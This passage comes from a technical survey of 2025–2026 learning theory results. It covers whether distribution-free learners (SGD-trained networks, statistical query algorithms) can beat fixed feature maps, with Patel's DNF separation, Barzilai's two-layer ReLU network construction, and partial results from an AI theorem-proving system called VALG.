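Two earlier results supported the second possibility. If a learner succeeds under every distribution using k correlational queries, then k + 1 fixed features represent the whole class. If a network starts with zero output and learns a class under every distribution from approximate gradients, then the class needs at most as many features as the network has weights. A counterexample therefore needs either a learner that also uses averages that depend only on the inputs, or a network whose initial output is not zero. Learning half-spaces requires such averages, but half-spaces need few features, so they are not a counterexample.

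The same view could explain why deep learning works in practice. Networks can represent many functions that no efficient algorithm can learn in the worst case, and theorists have long tried to identify the subclass that is learnable. Srebro, in *Is A Good Input Distribution All You Need?*, suggests that this may be the wrong approach, because perhaps every function is easy under the right input distribution. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (2026) develops this idea for learners that train on one distribution and are tested on another. The number of examples a deep model needs grows only with its number of parameters, so the main obstacle is computing time, and a suitable change of distribution can remove that obstacle even for SGD. This is a good reason to think that the distribution matters a great deal, but it does not rule out a class on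 which networks beat fixed features under every distribution.

Karchmer and Malach went further in 2025 with a theorem that would nearly rule out an advantage for networks that have to work on any kind of data. According to their lay summary, such a network is essentially no more powerful than a method that combines randomly chosen features. They concluded that distributional assumptions may be necessary to get the full benefit of gradient-based training.

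### A dimension for most targets

Their theorem concerns a network with S weights and outputs between −1 and 1. Training takes T steps on minibatches of size b, with every gradient entry rounded to a multiple of c. The product bc² has to be large enough for statistical queries to simulate SGD. (The theorem could not hold at very fine precision, as Karchmer and Malach point out, because SGD can then learn parities.)

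The conclusion uses a new quantity, the average probabilistic dimension complexity. Let μ be a prior, meaning a probability distribution over the targets in H. Then adc_(ε,δ)(μ) is the smallest r for which some probability distribution P over maps φ with r features satisfies

Pr_(h∼μ)( for every D: E_φ( min over w of err(⟨w, φ⟩; D, h) ) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The approximate dimension complexity of Kamath and colleagues requires the same condition for every h in H. Karchmer and Malach allow P to fail on a fraction δ of the targets. They argue that this is closer to practice, where an adversary rarely chooses the target, and that a few pathological functions should not make a whole class look complex.

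Now suppose that, for every target in H and every input distribution, training reaches an expected loss of at most 1/10, where the loss is half the squared error. The theorem then states that

adc_(ε,δ)(μ) ≤ poly(TS/c²)

for every prior μ and any constants ε, δ > 0. In other words, polynomially many random features would be enough for most targets, whatever the prior. The version in the ICML 2025 proceedings makes the same claim. It would explain why gradient descent cannot learn parities under every distribution, since random features cannot learn a typical parity either.

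### From SGD to a weakly predictive feature

The proof first replaces SGD with a statistical query algorithm that makes TS queries of tolerance c/8. Let d be the largest SQ dimension of H under any distribution. The lower bound for statistical queries then gives

d < 64(2TS + 1)/c².

For TS = 10⁹ and c = 0.01, this is about 1.3 × 10¹⁵.

The next step uses Sherstov's theorem on product distributions. If the target comes from μ and the input independently from D, then some set of targets and some set of inputs form a rectangle with discrepancy at least 1/(8d²). This lets two parties, one holding the target f and the other the input x, predict f(x) slightly better than chance. Each sends one bit, which indicates whether its part lies in the rectangle. A known inequality for such two-bit protocols then implies that two targets f and g drawn independently from μ satisfy

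E_(f,g)( ( E_D( f(x)g(x) ) )² ) ≥ 1/(32d²)⁴.

The left side is Abbe and Sandon's cross-predictability. If it is not too small, a random function g from the prior sometimes weakly predicts the target f, possibly after negation. Karchmer and Malach use a single labelled example (x, f(x)) to help decide whether to negate g, and predict the label of a new input z as g(z) · g(x) · f(x).

A shorter argument gives a stronger bound. If we draw d + 1 functions from μ, then by the definition of SQ dimension, two of them are either identical or have a correlation above 1/(d + 1) in absolute value. These functions form d(d + 1)/2 pairs, so a random pair is this strongly correlated with probability at least 2/(d(d + 1)). For d = 10, the average squared correlation is then at least 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, whereas the first bound gives about 10⁻¹⁴.

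This is an average over targets, but it extends to most of them. Call a target exceptional if a function g drawn from the prior is good for it with probability below 2δ/(d(d + 1)). Suppose the exceptional targets had total probability above δ. Applying the same argument to the prior restricted to these targets gives one of them, f, for which a function g from the restricted prior is good with probability at least 2/(d(d + 1)). A draw from the full prior is exceptional with probability above δ, so it is good for f with probability above 2δ/(d(d + 1)), which contradicts f being exceptional. Hence, for any fixed D, all but a fraction δ of the targets have weak predictors that a draw from the prior finds with probability at least 2δ/(d(d + 1)).

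### Boosting changes the distribution

The last step is boosting. Each round draws random functions until one is a weak predictor under the current, reweighted distribution. With the constants in Karchmer and Malach's proof, a weak predictor has an advantage of order d⁻⁸, and a random draw yields one with probability of order d⁻⁸. Boosting therefore takes about d¹⁶ rounds of about d⁸ draws each, or d^24.01 features in total once logarithmic factors are included. For the value of d above, this is about 10³⁶³ features, so the theorem would matter only as a statement about polynomial growth.

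The more serious problem is the order of the quantifiers. The argument for weak predictors fixes D first and then shows that most targets are fine. The exceptional targets may differ from one D to the next. Boosting needs the opposite order:

Proved: for every D, Pr_(f∼μ)( random features weakly predict f under D ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Needed: Pr_(f∼μ)( for every D, random features weakly predict f under D ) ≥ 1 − δ.

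The second statement is needed because the distributions in later rounds depend on the target. In Karchmer and Malach's lemma, the distribution of the features may also depend on D, and the booster draws from a different one in each round. But the definition of adc requires a single P, chosen before both D and the target.

Lines over a finite field show what can go wrong. Each of the p² targets is again true exactly on one line of a grid of p² points, and the SQ dimension stays below a constant however large the prime p is. Under uniform inputs, any two lines agree almost everywhere, since both are false on nearly the whole grid. A majority vote of a few random lines is therefore already very accurate, but it misses most of the target line. To correct this, a booster has to move about half of the weight to that line. The resulting distribution, D₂, puts probability 1/2 on the target line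 and 1/2 on the rest of the grid, spread evenly within each part. The table gives the target's correlation with other lines.

| Input distribution | Line that crosses the target line | Line parallel to the target line |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 − 4(p − 1)/p² | 1 − 4/p |
| D₂ | 0 | −1/(p − 1) |

Under D₂, a random line correlates noticeably with the target only if it is the target, which happens with probability 1/p². Nearly every other target is easy under D₂ because it is still false almost everywhere. So the first statement holds for D₂, with a rare exception for the one target that boosting has to deal with. A small SQ dimension limits the difficulty only under product distributions, where every target comes with the same input distribution.

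### A count against the bound

The example shows only a gap in the proof, because a different distribution over features might still work for lines. A counting argument disproves the bound from which the theorem follows, adc_(ε,δ)(μ) ≤ O(d^24.01).

Deleting an arbitrary set of points from each of the p² lines gives a class of functions. There are p³ pairs of a line and a point on it, so there are 2^(p³) such classes. Within each class, two functions from different lines are both true on at most one point, so the VC dimension is at most 2. The SQ dimension of every class is below a single constant that does not depend on p. If the bound were correct, a constant number of random features would be enough for each class.

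Suppose that, for one of these classes with a uniform prior and ε = δ = 0.1, some P over maps with r features satisfies the definition. The condition then holds for at least 90% of the targets. For each of these targets, the minimax theorem gives a random choice of weights for each map that labels each input correctly with probability at least 0.9. If we draw k maps independently, the majority vote of the resulting k linear rules is wrong on a given input with probability at most e^(−0.32k). So if k is slightly larger than 12.5 ln p, some fixed choice of k maps works for all these targets and all inputs at once.

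Few classes have such a representation. The linear rules on one map with r features form a sign matrix of rank at most r, and there are only 2^(O(rp² log p)) sign patterns of this rank. Together, k maps allow 2^(O(rp² log² p)) combinations. The remaining 10% of the lines can lose any of their points, which contributes a factor of at most 2^(0.1p³), and choosing which lines these are contributes at most 2^(p²). Since there are 2^(p³) classes, most of them need

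r ≥ Ω(p / log² p)

features. With explicit constants, r exceeds 30,000 when p is about a billion. The SQ dimension stays constant while r grows without limit, so no function of the SQ dimension alone can bound adc.

The count also affects a second claim in the paper. Kamath and colleagues had asked whether a class can have an approximate dimension that depends only on the error while its exact dimension grows with n. Karchmer and Malach claimed such a gap for the average version, based on classes whose matrices contain no large block of ones. The classes made from lines are of this type, and most of them have no such gap, though some other class might.

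The theorem about SGD may still be true, because it assumes a learner that succeeds under every distribution without being told which, and this is a stronger assumption than a small SQ dimension. Feldman proved that lines have no efficient statistical query learner of this kind. But the theorem's proof uses only the SQ dimension, so it doesn't establish the theorem. It does support the weaker statement that, for any distribution D fixed in advance, a random function from the prior has a reasonable chance of weakly predicting most targets.

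### The two questions of 2026

Feldman and colleagues posed the problem at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) in terms of the exact dimension complexity and without a prior over targets. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) restate both of the problem's questions in full in *VALG*.

The first is about networks. Is there a constant C for which the following holds for every class H on n-bit inputs and every ε < 1/4? Suppose some fully connected ReLU network with S parameters, trained by SGD for T steps with some step size, reaches an expected error of at most ε for every h in H under every D. Then

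dc(H) ≤ C · T · S.

The second is about statistical queries, and the inputs may come from any domain. Suppose some algorithm, possibly randomized, makes m queries of tolerance τ and reaches an expected error of at most ε < 1/4 for every h in H under every D. Is there a constant C, the same for all classes and algorithms, such that

dc(H) ≤ C · m/τ² ?

In both questions, the designer must choose the algorithm, including the network's size, the step size and the number of steps, before knowing D or h. The right-hand sides measure the time or data that learning takes. A step of SGD on one example computes a derivative for each of the S parameters, so T steps take time proportional to TS. Answering m queries to within τ takes about m/τ² examples if each query gets a fresh sample. A positive answer would therefore mean that the time or number of examples a distribution-free learner of either kind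 needs is, up to a constant factor, at least the number of fixed features the class needs.

Parities are consistent with a positive answer to the second question. Learning them to an error below 1/4 requires m/τ² to be at least 2ⁿ − 1 if the learner is deterministic, and 2ⁿ features are always enough. The first question specifies a fully connected ReLU network that starts from random Gaussian weights. Such a network has no program stored in it, so the question excludes the contrived network that simulates Gaussian elimination. Barzilai notes that researchers strongly believe ordinary networks trained by standard gradient methods need time comparable to the dimension complexity to learn parities. This has not been proved.

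Classes with a small VC dimension and a large dimension complexity also leave this question open. The statistical query learners known for them worked only when D was known, and Barzilai points out that for standard networks, finding a function that fits the sample can be computationally hard.

The limit on the error matters because a learner can get an error close to 1/2 after learning almost nothing. For example, the class of all labellings of N inputs has dimension complexity N. Under uniform inputs, a learner that has learned K of the labels and guesses the rest has an average error of (1 − K/N)/2. An error of 0.49 requires only 2% of the labels, but an error below 0.25 requires more than half of them. The exact limit matters less for statistical query learners, since boosting can reduce any constant error below 1/2 with polynomial overhead. Changing the limit could change the constant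 C or the size of a gap, but not whether the gap is polynomial.

It is fair to require an exact feature map, even though the learner may be wrong on a quarter of the inputs, because the learner has to succeed under every distribution. By the minimax theorem, some mixture of its outputs for different distributions then labels every input correctly with probability at least 1 − ε. The target is therefore exactly the sign of a weighted sum of functions that the learner can output. It is unclear whether a small set of features can represent these functions for all targets at once.

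### Partial results by an AI system

VALG is an AI system for learning theory research that formulates and proves theorems. When it cannot prove a statement, it tries a related one with additional assumptions and keeps track of the difference. In a paper dated September 11, 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran it on nine questions from five of the COLT 2026 open problems. It fully answered two. For the two questions discussed here, it proved positive results in special cases.

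The most complete of these covers odd targets, meaning that h(−x) = −h(x) for every input. The network has one hidden layer and no bias terms, so its output is f(x) = Σ aᵢ max(0, ⟨wᵢ, x⟩). Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, it satisfies

f(x) − f(−x) = Σ aᵢ⟨wᵢ, x⟩,

which is linear in x. If the network labels both x and −x correctly and the target is odd, then this linear function also has the right sign at x.

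If the target is not a linear rule on the raw bits, there is a set of at most n + 1 inputs on which no linear rule fully agrees with it. Under the uniform distribution on these inputs and their negatives, which are at most 2(n + 1) points, the network is wrong on at least one point whatever its weights, so its error is at least 1/(2(n + 1)). Therefore, if a network achieves a smaller error for every target and every distribution, every target must be a linear rule, and so dc(H) ≤ n, which is below TS. For n = 100, this argument requires an error below 1/202, or about 0.005, whereas the open problem allows any error up to 0.25.

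The identity holds for all weights, regardless of training, so a network of this form cannot represent a nonlinear odd target such as the parity of three bits, although a network with bias terms can. The theorem therefore limits what this particular architecture can express, and implies little about what SGD can learn on a more flexible one.

A second theorem allows any constant number of layers L, but again no bias terms. It assumes that, with high probability over the starting weights, no hidden unit can switch between its active and inactive range on any of the 2ⁿ inputs during training. The network's output is then a linear combination of fixed features, one for each path from an input bit through the layers. Each feature equals its input bit if every unit on the path is active, and zero otherwise. The number of paths is the product of the number of inputs and the widths of the hidden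 layers, which is at most S^L. A network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units each has 20,100 weights and a million paths.

The conclusion is weaker than the one in the open problem, which asks for an exact feature map with at most C · T · S features, because it only bounds the approximate dimension complexity by a power of S. The assumption is also very restrictive. With Gaussian starting weights, the 2ⁿ inputs to a first-layer unit are distributed roughly like a standard Gaussian, so the smallest in absolute value is typically around 2⁻ⁿ, or 10⁻⁹ for n = 30. The weights may move only about that far during all of training. Unless the network is exponentially large, such a small change leaves nearly all of its initial random labels unchanged, so the network can hardly learn anything.

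For statistical queries, VALG's theorem follows the minimax argument above. Fix a rule for how the oracle answers, and average the learner's final prediction at each input over its internal randomness. This gives one function for each rule. Let R be the number of dimensions that these functions span, over all possible rules. For every target h, some combination F of them satisfies

h(x) · F(x) ≥ 1 − 2ε > 1/2 for every x.

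A basis of the space is therefore a fixed feature map for the whole class, so the dimension complexity dc(H) is at most R. If R is at most polynomial in m/τ², so is dc(H).

The theorem assumes this bound on R, and the hard part of the question is whether the bound holds. If the learner is deterministic and the oracle rounds every answer to a multiple of 2τ, there are at most (1 + 1/τ)^m possible sequences of answers, and so at most that many final predictors. With 100 queries of tolerance 0.01, these predictors could span up to about 10²⁰⁰ dimensions, while m/τ² is only a million. Learners choose later queries based on earlier answers, and the definition of a statistical query does not force the resulting predictors into a small common space. Patel's negative answer, from the same month, implies that for some efficient learners R is larger than any polynomial in m/τ².

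## September 2026: A class learnable by statistical queries under every distribution but not by few fixed features

Patel answered the statistical query question of Feldman and colleagues with a class of DNF formulas whose terms use separate groups of bits. The proof combines Razborov and Sherstov's bound on sign rank with a faster algorithm for learning conjunctions, which Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications*, had published the year before. (Patel reports finding the ideas without AI tools.)

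### The class and its dimension complexity

Divide m³ input bits into m blocks of m² bits each, and write x_i for the bits in block i. The learner knows which bits belong to which block. Each target has the form

c(x) = ψ₁(x₁) OR ψ₂(x₂) OR … OR ψ_m(x_m),

where ψ_i is a conjunction of literals from block i. A conjunction may be empty, in which case it is always true. For m = 2, there are two blocks of four bits, and one target is "bit 1 is true and bit 3 is false, or bits 6 and 7 are both true". There are at most 3^(m³) targets, so about 1.1m³/ε examples are enough to determine the target to within error ε.

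Razborov and Sherstov's sign-rank bound for an AND of m ORs carries over to this class. If y is fixed, the negation of their function f(x, y) is a DNF formula in x with one term per block, so it is one of Patel's targets. The number of fixed features that represent the class exactly is therefore at least the sign rank of their matrix, and

dc(class) ≥ 2^(Ω(m)).

This bound is tight up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, because the best known feature map for DNFs on m³ bits has about 2^m features. The random-projection argument extends the bound to kernels with infinitely many features. The logarithm of the product of the number of targets and the number of inputs is below 1.8m³, so every kernel's margin on this class is at most 2^(−Ω(m)).

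### A weak learner

For any input distribution D and any target c, if one of the two labels has probability above 1/2 + 1/(10m), always predicting that label beats a coin toss by enough. Otherwise, c is true with probability at least 1/2 − 1/(10m), which is more than 1/3. Whenever c is true, at least one of its m conjunctions is true, so some ψ_i is true with probability at least 1/(3m).

This conjunction is never true when c is false. It therefore agrees with c whenever c is false, and also whenever ψ_i itself is true:

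Pr( ψ_i = c ) = Pr( c is false ) + Pr( ψ_i is true ) ≥ 1/2 − 1/(10m) + 1/(3m) > 1/2 + 1/(5m).

For m = 1,000, some conjunction on a single block thus predicts at least 50.02% of the labels correctly.

The learner is not given i or ψ_i. For each block in turn, it searches for the conjunction on that block that best predicts the label of the whole input. Usually no conjunction fits these labels perfectly, because two inputs with the same bits in block i can have different labels. The learner therefore needs an agnostic algorithm, which outputs a rule with error at most OPT + η, where OPT is the smallest error of any conjunction on the block.

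With η = 1/(100m), the rule for the right block has error at most 1/2 − 1/(6m). The learner runs the agnostic algorithm on every block, estimates the errors of the m resulting rules and the two constant rules with one query each, and keeps the best. Under every distribution, the rule it keeps beats a coin toss by at least 1/(20m).

### A polynomial for conjunctions

Until 2025, the fastest published agnostic learner for conjunctions was polynomial regression. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let k be the number of bits. Regression finds the polynomial p of degree at most D that minimizes the average of |p(x) − y|. If some polynomial of this degree is within η of the best conjunction on every input, this minimum is at most OPT + η.

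To turn p into a rule, the learner predicts "true" when p(x) exceeds a threshold. For a threshold chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of a wrong prediction on (x, y) is at most |p(x) − y|. So some threshold gives an error of at most OPT + η. The method has complexity k^(O(D)) and needs only statistical queries.

To see how large the degree has to be, let v be the number of the conjunction's literals that are false on x. The conjunction is true exactly when v = 0. Since v is a linear function of the bits, a polynomial of degree D in v has degree at most D in the bits. Diakonikolas and colleagues construct a polynomial in v that equals 1 at v = 0 and is close to 0 when v is between 1 and some cutoff r.

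They use the Chebyshev polynomial T_d. It has degree d, stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, equals 1 at 1, and rises with slope at least d² beyond that point. Let d be at least 2√r and set

q(v) = T_d( (r − v)/(r − 1) ) / T_d( r/(r − 1) ).

For v from 1 to r, the argument in the numerator lies between 0 and 1, so the numerator is at most 1 in absolute value. The argument in the denominator exceeds 1 by 1/(r − 1), so the denominator is at least 1 + d²/(r − 1), which is more than 5. Hence |q(v)| is below 1/5 for v from 1 to r, while q(0) = 1. Raising q to a power of order log(1/η) brings |q(v)| below η for these v, and the resulting polynomial has degree of order √r · log(1/η).

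The smallest useful example has r = 4 and d = 4, with T₄(t) = 8t⁴ − 8t² + 1:

| False literals v | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q(v) | 1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 1 | 8.0 |

The polynomial stays small up to v = 7, returns to 1 at v = 8, and grows quickly after that, so it is useful only on inputs that violate few of the conjunction's literals.

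To cover all inputs, the cutoff r has to be k, which makes the degree of order √k, the lowest order possible for polynomials. *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions* (Chen, Patel and Servedio, 2025) reports that Klivans and Sherstov proved a lower bound for any fixed set of functions, polynomial or not. If linear combinations of the functions approximate every k-bit conjunction at every input, the set has at least 2^(Ω(√k)) members. On a block of k = m² bits, this is 2^(Ω(m)), so a learner that relies on such an approximation has no advantage over fixed features for the whole class.

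### Letting the distribution decide where to approximate

The learner of Diakonikolas and colleagues needs the approximation only on parts of the input space that it chooses using D. They describe the learner for disjunctions, which are negated conjunctions. For conjunctions, it works as follows.

Let ψ be the best conjunction. The learner keeps a set U of undecided inputs, which at first contains every input. A literal is heavy if it belongs to ψ and is false on at least a fraction k^(−1/3) of U, measured by probability under D. In each round, the learner guesses either a heavy literal or that there is none:

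- Suppose it guesses a heavy literal. Then ψ is false wherever this literal is false, so the learner labels those inputs "false" and removes them from U. This removes at least a fraction k^(−1/3) of U.
- Suppose it guesses that there is none. Then ψ contains no literal that is false on that large a fraction of U, and the learner ignores all such literals. Of the others, fewer than 2k^(2/3) are false on average, so at most 4k^(2/3) are false on at least half of U. The learner runs polynomial regression on this half, with a degree of about k^(1/3), labels its inputs and removes them.

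After about k^(1/3) · ln(1/η) correct guesses, the undecided inputs have probability at most η. Each round has at most 2k + 1 possible guesses, so the learner can try every sequence of guesses and keep the rule with the smallest estimated error. The number of queries and 1/τ are both about 2^(k^(1/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

The power 1/3 comes from balancing two terms in the exponent. If the regression has to handle up to r false literals, the guesses contribute about k/r and the regression about √r. These are equal when r = k^(2/3), which makes each about k^(1/3).

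The learner finds which literals are often false on U through queries about the inputs that don't use the labels. Correlational queries cannot be made without the labels, and Diakonikolas and colleagues note that agnostic learners for conjunctions that use only correlational queries have complexity 2^(Ω(√k)). A simpler argument works for Patel's class. If a deterministic learner succeeds under every distribution with N correlational queries, then dc ≤ N + 1, so it needs 2^(Ω(m)) queries even for weak learning.

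Chen and colleagues reached the same bound at about the same time by a different method. Their learner draws k^(1/3) examples labeled "true", and the method depends on the best conjunction ψ being true on all of them. In that case, every literal in ψ involves a bit on which all the examples agree. The learner then runs regression only on a ball of inputs, those that differ from the first example in at most k^(2/3) of these shared bits. Inside the ball, ψ has at most k^(2/3) false literals, so a polynomial of degree about k^(1/3) is enough. Outside it, the learner predicts "false".

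So few examples are enough because each example outside the current ball removes more than k^(2/3) bits from the shared set, and this happens fewer than k^(1/3) times. As long as more than a fraction η of the inputs that are labeled "true" and satisfy ψ lie outside the ball, the next such example falls outside with probability above η. The draw therefore succeeds with probability at least about η^(k^(1/3)), apart from a similar factor for drawing only examples that satisfy ψ. The learner repeats the procedure often enough to make up for this low probability. Patel's proof uses the version by Diakonikolas and colleagues because they had already written it in terms of statistical queries.

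Both methods are slow because they have to handle arbitrary distributions. *Agnostic Learning of Disjunctions on Symmetric Distributions* (2014) gives a learner with running time k^(O(log(1/η))) for distributions that are unchanged by permuting the bits. With η = 1/(100m) and k = m², this is only m^(O(log m)). But the bits in a block may follow any distribution, and boosting changes that distribution further.

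### Boosting and the size of the gap

On a block of k = m² bits, k^(1/3) = m^(2/3), so the weak learner's complexity is about 2^(m^(2/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Because the learner works under every distribution, boosting for statistical queries can reduce its error to 0.01. With an advantage of 1/(20m), boosting takes about 920m² rounds, which adds little to the exponent.

The next table shows why the proof needs both the new conjunction learner and the known blocks. Its entries are exponents of 2, without constants and logarithmic factors.

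| Method | Exponent | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fixed features (lower bound) | m | 1,000 |
| Boosted polynomial regression on each block | √(m²) = m | 1,000 |
| Boosted 2025 conjunction learner on all m³ bits | (m³)^(1/3) = m | 1,000 |
| Boosted 2025 conjunction learner on each block | (m²)^(1/3) = m^(2/3) | 100 |

The result is about growth rates, and the omitted factors matter a great deal at m = 1,000. Without them, the bounds are 2^1000 (about 10³⁰¹) features and a learning complexity of 2^100 (about 10³⁰). But with η = 1/(100m), the conjunction learner needs about 1,150 rounds of guesses, each with about two million options, so the guesses alone bring its exponent to about 24,000. Even if the constant in the lower bound were 1, the learner's exponent would fall below m only once m reached several billion.

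The learner's cost is still more than polynomial in the m³ input bits. Patel fixes this by scaling the class down. Let the inputs have n bits, and let the targets depend on only m³ of them, where m = (log₂ n)^(3/2). Leaving out logarithmic factors in the exponent, the two costs become

learner: 2^(m^(2/3)) = 2^(log₂ n) = n,

fixed features: 2^(Ω(m)) = 2^(Ω((log₂ n)^(3/2))) = n^(Ω(√(log₂ n))).

Reducing m slightly, by a power of log log n, makes up for the factors omitted from the learner's cost, and the number of features still grows faster than any polynomial in n. For n = 2^100, the formulas give m = 1,000, and the comparison is between n and n^10. For n = 2^10,000, it is between n and n^100.

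Feldman and colleagues had asked whether dc(H) is always at most a constant times the number of queries divided by τ². For the scaled-down class, an efficient learner has a ratio polynomial in n, but dc(H) is superpolynomial. So the bound fails, even if the constant is replaced with a polynomial.

A faster learner for Patel's class would widen the gap, but it would also learn ordinary DNFs faster. If every block contains a copy of the same m² bits, the targets include every DNF with m terms on those bits. The fastest known distribution-free algorithm for such formulas takes time about 2^(m^(2/3)).

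### Small error instead of exact representation

Razborov and Sherstov's bound applies to features that represent every target without a mistake on any input. A learner is allowed some mistakes, and for some classes a small random feature map is accurate enough even though an exact map must be huge. Is Patel's class one of them?

Far fewer features are enough under any one distribution that the designer knows. For example, suppose the inputs are uniform, m = 1,000 and the allowed error is 0.01. A conjunction of 17 or more literals is true with probability at most 2^(−17), so dropping all such conjunctions from a target changes at most 0.8% of the labels. The designer can use every conjunction of up to 16 literals within a block as a feature, which gives about 3 × 10⁹⁰ features, compared with 2^1000, or about 10³⁰¹.

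The conjunction learner gives a similar bound for every other known distribution D. For each sequence of guesses, D alone determines which inputs the learner removes in each round and where it runs regression. The labels only determine which sequence is right and which polynomial fits. A designer who knows D can therefore list all the regions in advance. The features are products of about m^(2/3) bits from a block, each multiplied by a function that is 1 inside one of these regions and 0 outside.

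A weighted sum of these features is within 1/(4m) of ψ_i, except on inputs of total probability at most ε/m. Adding the sums for all m blocks and subtracting 1/2 gives a linear predictor with error at most ε. So for every D, about 2^(m^(2/3)) features are enough, again up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This roughly matches the complexity of the statistical query learner, so the separation disappears if the features may depend on D and small errors are acceptable.

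The remaining case is a single random map, chosen before D, that has to give small error under every distribution. Patel's proof gives no lower bound on the size of such a map. A superpolynomial lower bound at a constant error rate would be hard to prove, because it would also settle the old problem about threshold circuits that Kamath and colleagues pointed out.

Boosting does not necessarily close this gap. It turns a small error under every distribution into zero error, but its output is a majority vote of linear rules, and such a vote need not be a linear rule over the same features.

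The XOR of two bits shows the difference. No linear rule on the raw bits computes it, but under every distribution some linear rule has error at most 1/4. For each of the four inputs, there is a linear rule that is wrong only on that input. The majority vote of any three of these rules computes XOR exactly, because at most one of them is wrong on any input.

For correlational queries, the minimax argument gave an exact feature map because it averaged the queries, and the average is linear in them. Here the votes are signs of linear rules whose weights depend on the target. Making the vote linear would require a separate feature for every possible rule, and p features on N inputs can produce up to about N^p rules. Patel's class has N = 2^(m³) inputs, so N^p exceeds 2^m even for p = 1, and the exact lower bound gives no useful lower bound on p.

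## October 2026: A gradient-trained network that learns the same class

Patel's learner answers the question about statistical queries, but it fits polynomials and combines them by boosting, which is not how neural networks are trained. In October 2026, Barzilai showed that a two-layer ReLU network trained with gradient steps learns the same class of targets, in which the label is an OR of m conjunctions on m separate blocks of m² bits.

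For every m ≥ 2 and ε < 1/4, the network reaches an expected error of at most ε for every target under every input distribution. Training takes at most

exp( O( m^(2/3) · log²(m/ε) ) )

arithmetic operations, which matches Patel's learner up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The class needs at least 2^(Ω(m)) fixed features, so for large m the features outnumber the operations.

To compare the two directly, fix ε, let R be a time budget and set m = (log R)^(4/3), rounded down. The exponent of the training time is then about (log R)^(8/9), apart from factors of log log R. This is smaller than log R, so training finishes within the budget once R is large enough. The number of fixed features is at least

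2^(Ω(m)) = R^( Ω( (log R)^(1/3) ) ).

For log R = 1,000, the formula gives a lower bound of about R¹⁰, ignoring constants. The exponent 1/3 comes from a convenient choice of m, and any exponent below 1/2 would also work. The open problem asked for a bound on the number of features proportional to the training time, but here no polynomial in the training time is enough.

Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier separation also held under every distribution, but its gap was only polynomial.

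### The network and its training

The network receives each block as a list x̄ᵢ of 2m² literals, which are the block's m² bits and their negations, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A literal is active if its value is 1. Exactly one of each bit and its negation is active, so every block has m² active literals.

Each block has J hidden units of its own, and these units have no connections to the other blocks. The output is

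F(x) = a₀ + Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · max( 0, ⟨wᵢⱼ, x̄ᵢ⟩ + bᵢⱼ ).

The initial hidden weights are very small Gaussian numbers, the biases bᵢⱼ are uniform between −2m² and 2m², and each output weight is +1/√(mJ) or −1/√(mJ) at random. Training has two stages:

1. The algorithm draws a batch of B examples. For each example and each hidden unit, it adds a fresh Gaussian number to the unit's bias and then computes the gradient of the average logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yF(x))). Every hidden weight and bias moves by exactly 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, or stays put if its derivative is zero. The algorithm then discards the noise.
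2. The hidden layer stays fixed while the algorithm takes T steps of SGD on the output weights, with a new example at each step. If the vector of output weights becomes too long, the algorithm shortens it to a set maximum length. The final network uses the average of the output weights over all the steps.

The batch size B is a constant times (m/ε)⁴. The width J is exp( C₀³ · m^(2/3) · log²(m/ε) ), where C₀ is a large constant. T is J times a polynomial factor. The settings depend only on m and ε, so the same algorithm runs on every distribution and target.

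### How a hidden unit becomes a counter

Take m = 2, so that a block has four bits and eight literals, and let its conjunction be "bit 1 is true and bit 3 is false". Suppose two examples in the batch have the bits 1100 and 1001 in this block. Both satisfy the conjunction, so both have the label +1.

Suppose a hidden unit has bias −4, a positive output weight, and initial weights small enough to ignore for now. Without noise, the unit is inactive on every example, so all its derivatives are zero. If the noise exceeds 4 on these two examples and no others, only these two contribute to the unit's gradient. Both have the label +1, so raising the weight of a literal active in either of them lowers the loss. The sign step raises each such weight by 1 and raises the bias to −3.

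| Literal | Value in 1100 | Value in 1001 | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| bit 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| not bit 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bit 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| not bit 2 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| bit 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not bit 3 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| bit 4 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| not bit 4 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

On a new input, four literals are active, and each adds 1 to the weighted sum except "not bit 1" and "bit 3", which add 0. With the bias of −3, the total is 1 minus the number of those two literals that are active. For 1101 the total is 4 − 3 = 1, for 0101 it is 3 − 3 = 0, and for 0111 it is 2 − 3 = −1. After the ReLU the outputs are 1, 0 and 0, so this one unit computes the conjunction exactly.

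In general, let U be the set of examples on which the noise activates the unit, all with the label +1, and let Z be the set of literals that are inactive in every example in U. Write |x|_Z for the number of literals in Z that are active on a new input x. If the unit starts with weights w, bias b and a positive output weight, the sum inside its ReLU after the step is

(b + m² + 1) − |x|_Z + ⟨w, x̄⟩.

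The set Z has one literal for each bit on which all the examples in U agree. So |x|_Z is the number of these bits on which x differs from the examples. The conjunction learner of Chen, Patel and Servedio used the same count to define its ball of inputs.

Using only the sign of the gradient keeps the sum a plain count. If U had three examples and a bit was true in two, an ordinary gradient step would typically raise that bit's weight about twice as much as its negation's. The negated inputs matter for a similar reason. If each bit were a single input of +1 or −1, the sign step would generally move its weight even when the examples disagreed on it.

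Few units undergo this change. A suitable unit has a bias near −m², while the noise has a standard deviation of only m²/(C₀√(log B)), so the noise must be about C₀√(log B) standard deviations above zero to activate it. Barzilai shows that, for a given set U of at most s examples, the noise activates a suitable unit on exactly those examples with probability at least B^(−4C₀²s). The width J is large enough to compensate for this low probability.

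### A few positive examples suffice

The network needs a counter that works for the conjunction ψ on each block, under whatever distribution supplies the inputs. The proof finds one by choosing examples from the batch. It fixes a cutoff r and starts with U empty and Z containing all 2m² literals. As long as some batch example satisfies ψ but has more than r active literals in Z, the procedure adds that example to U. Each addition removes at least r + 1 literals from Z, so the procedure stops after at most s = 2m²/(r + 1) additions.

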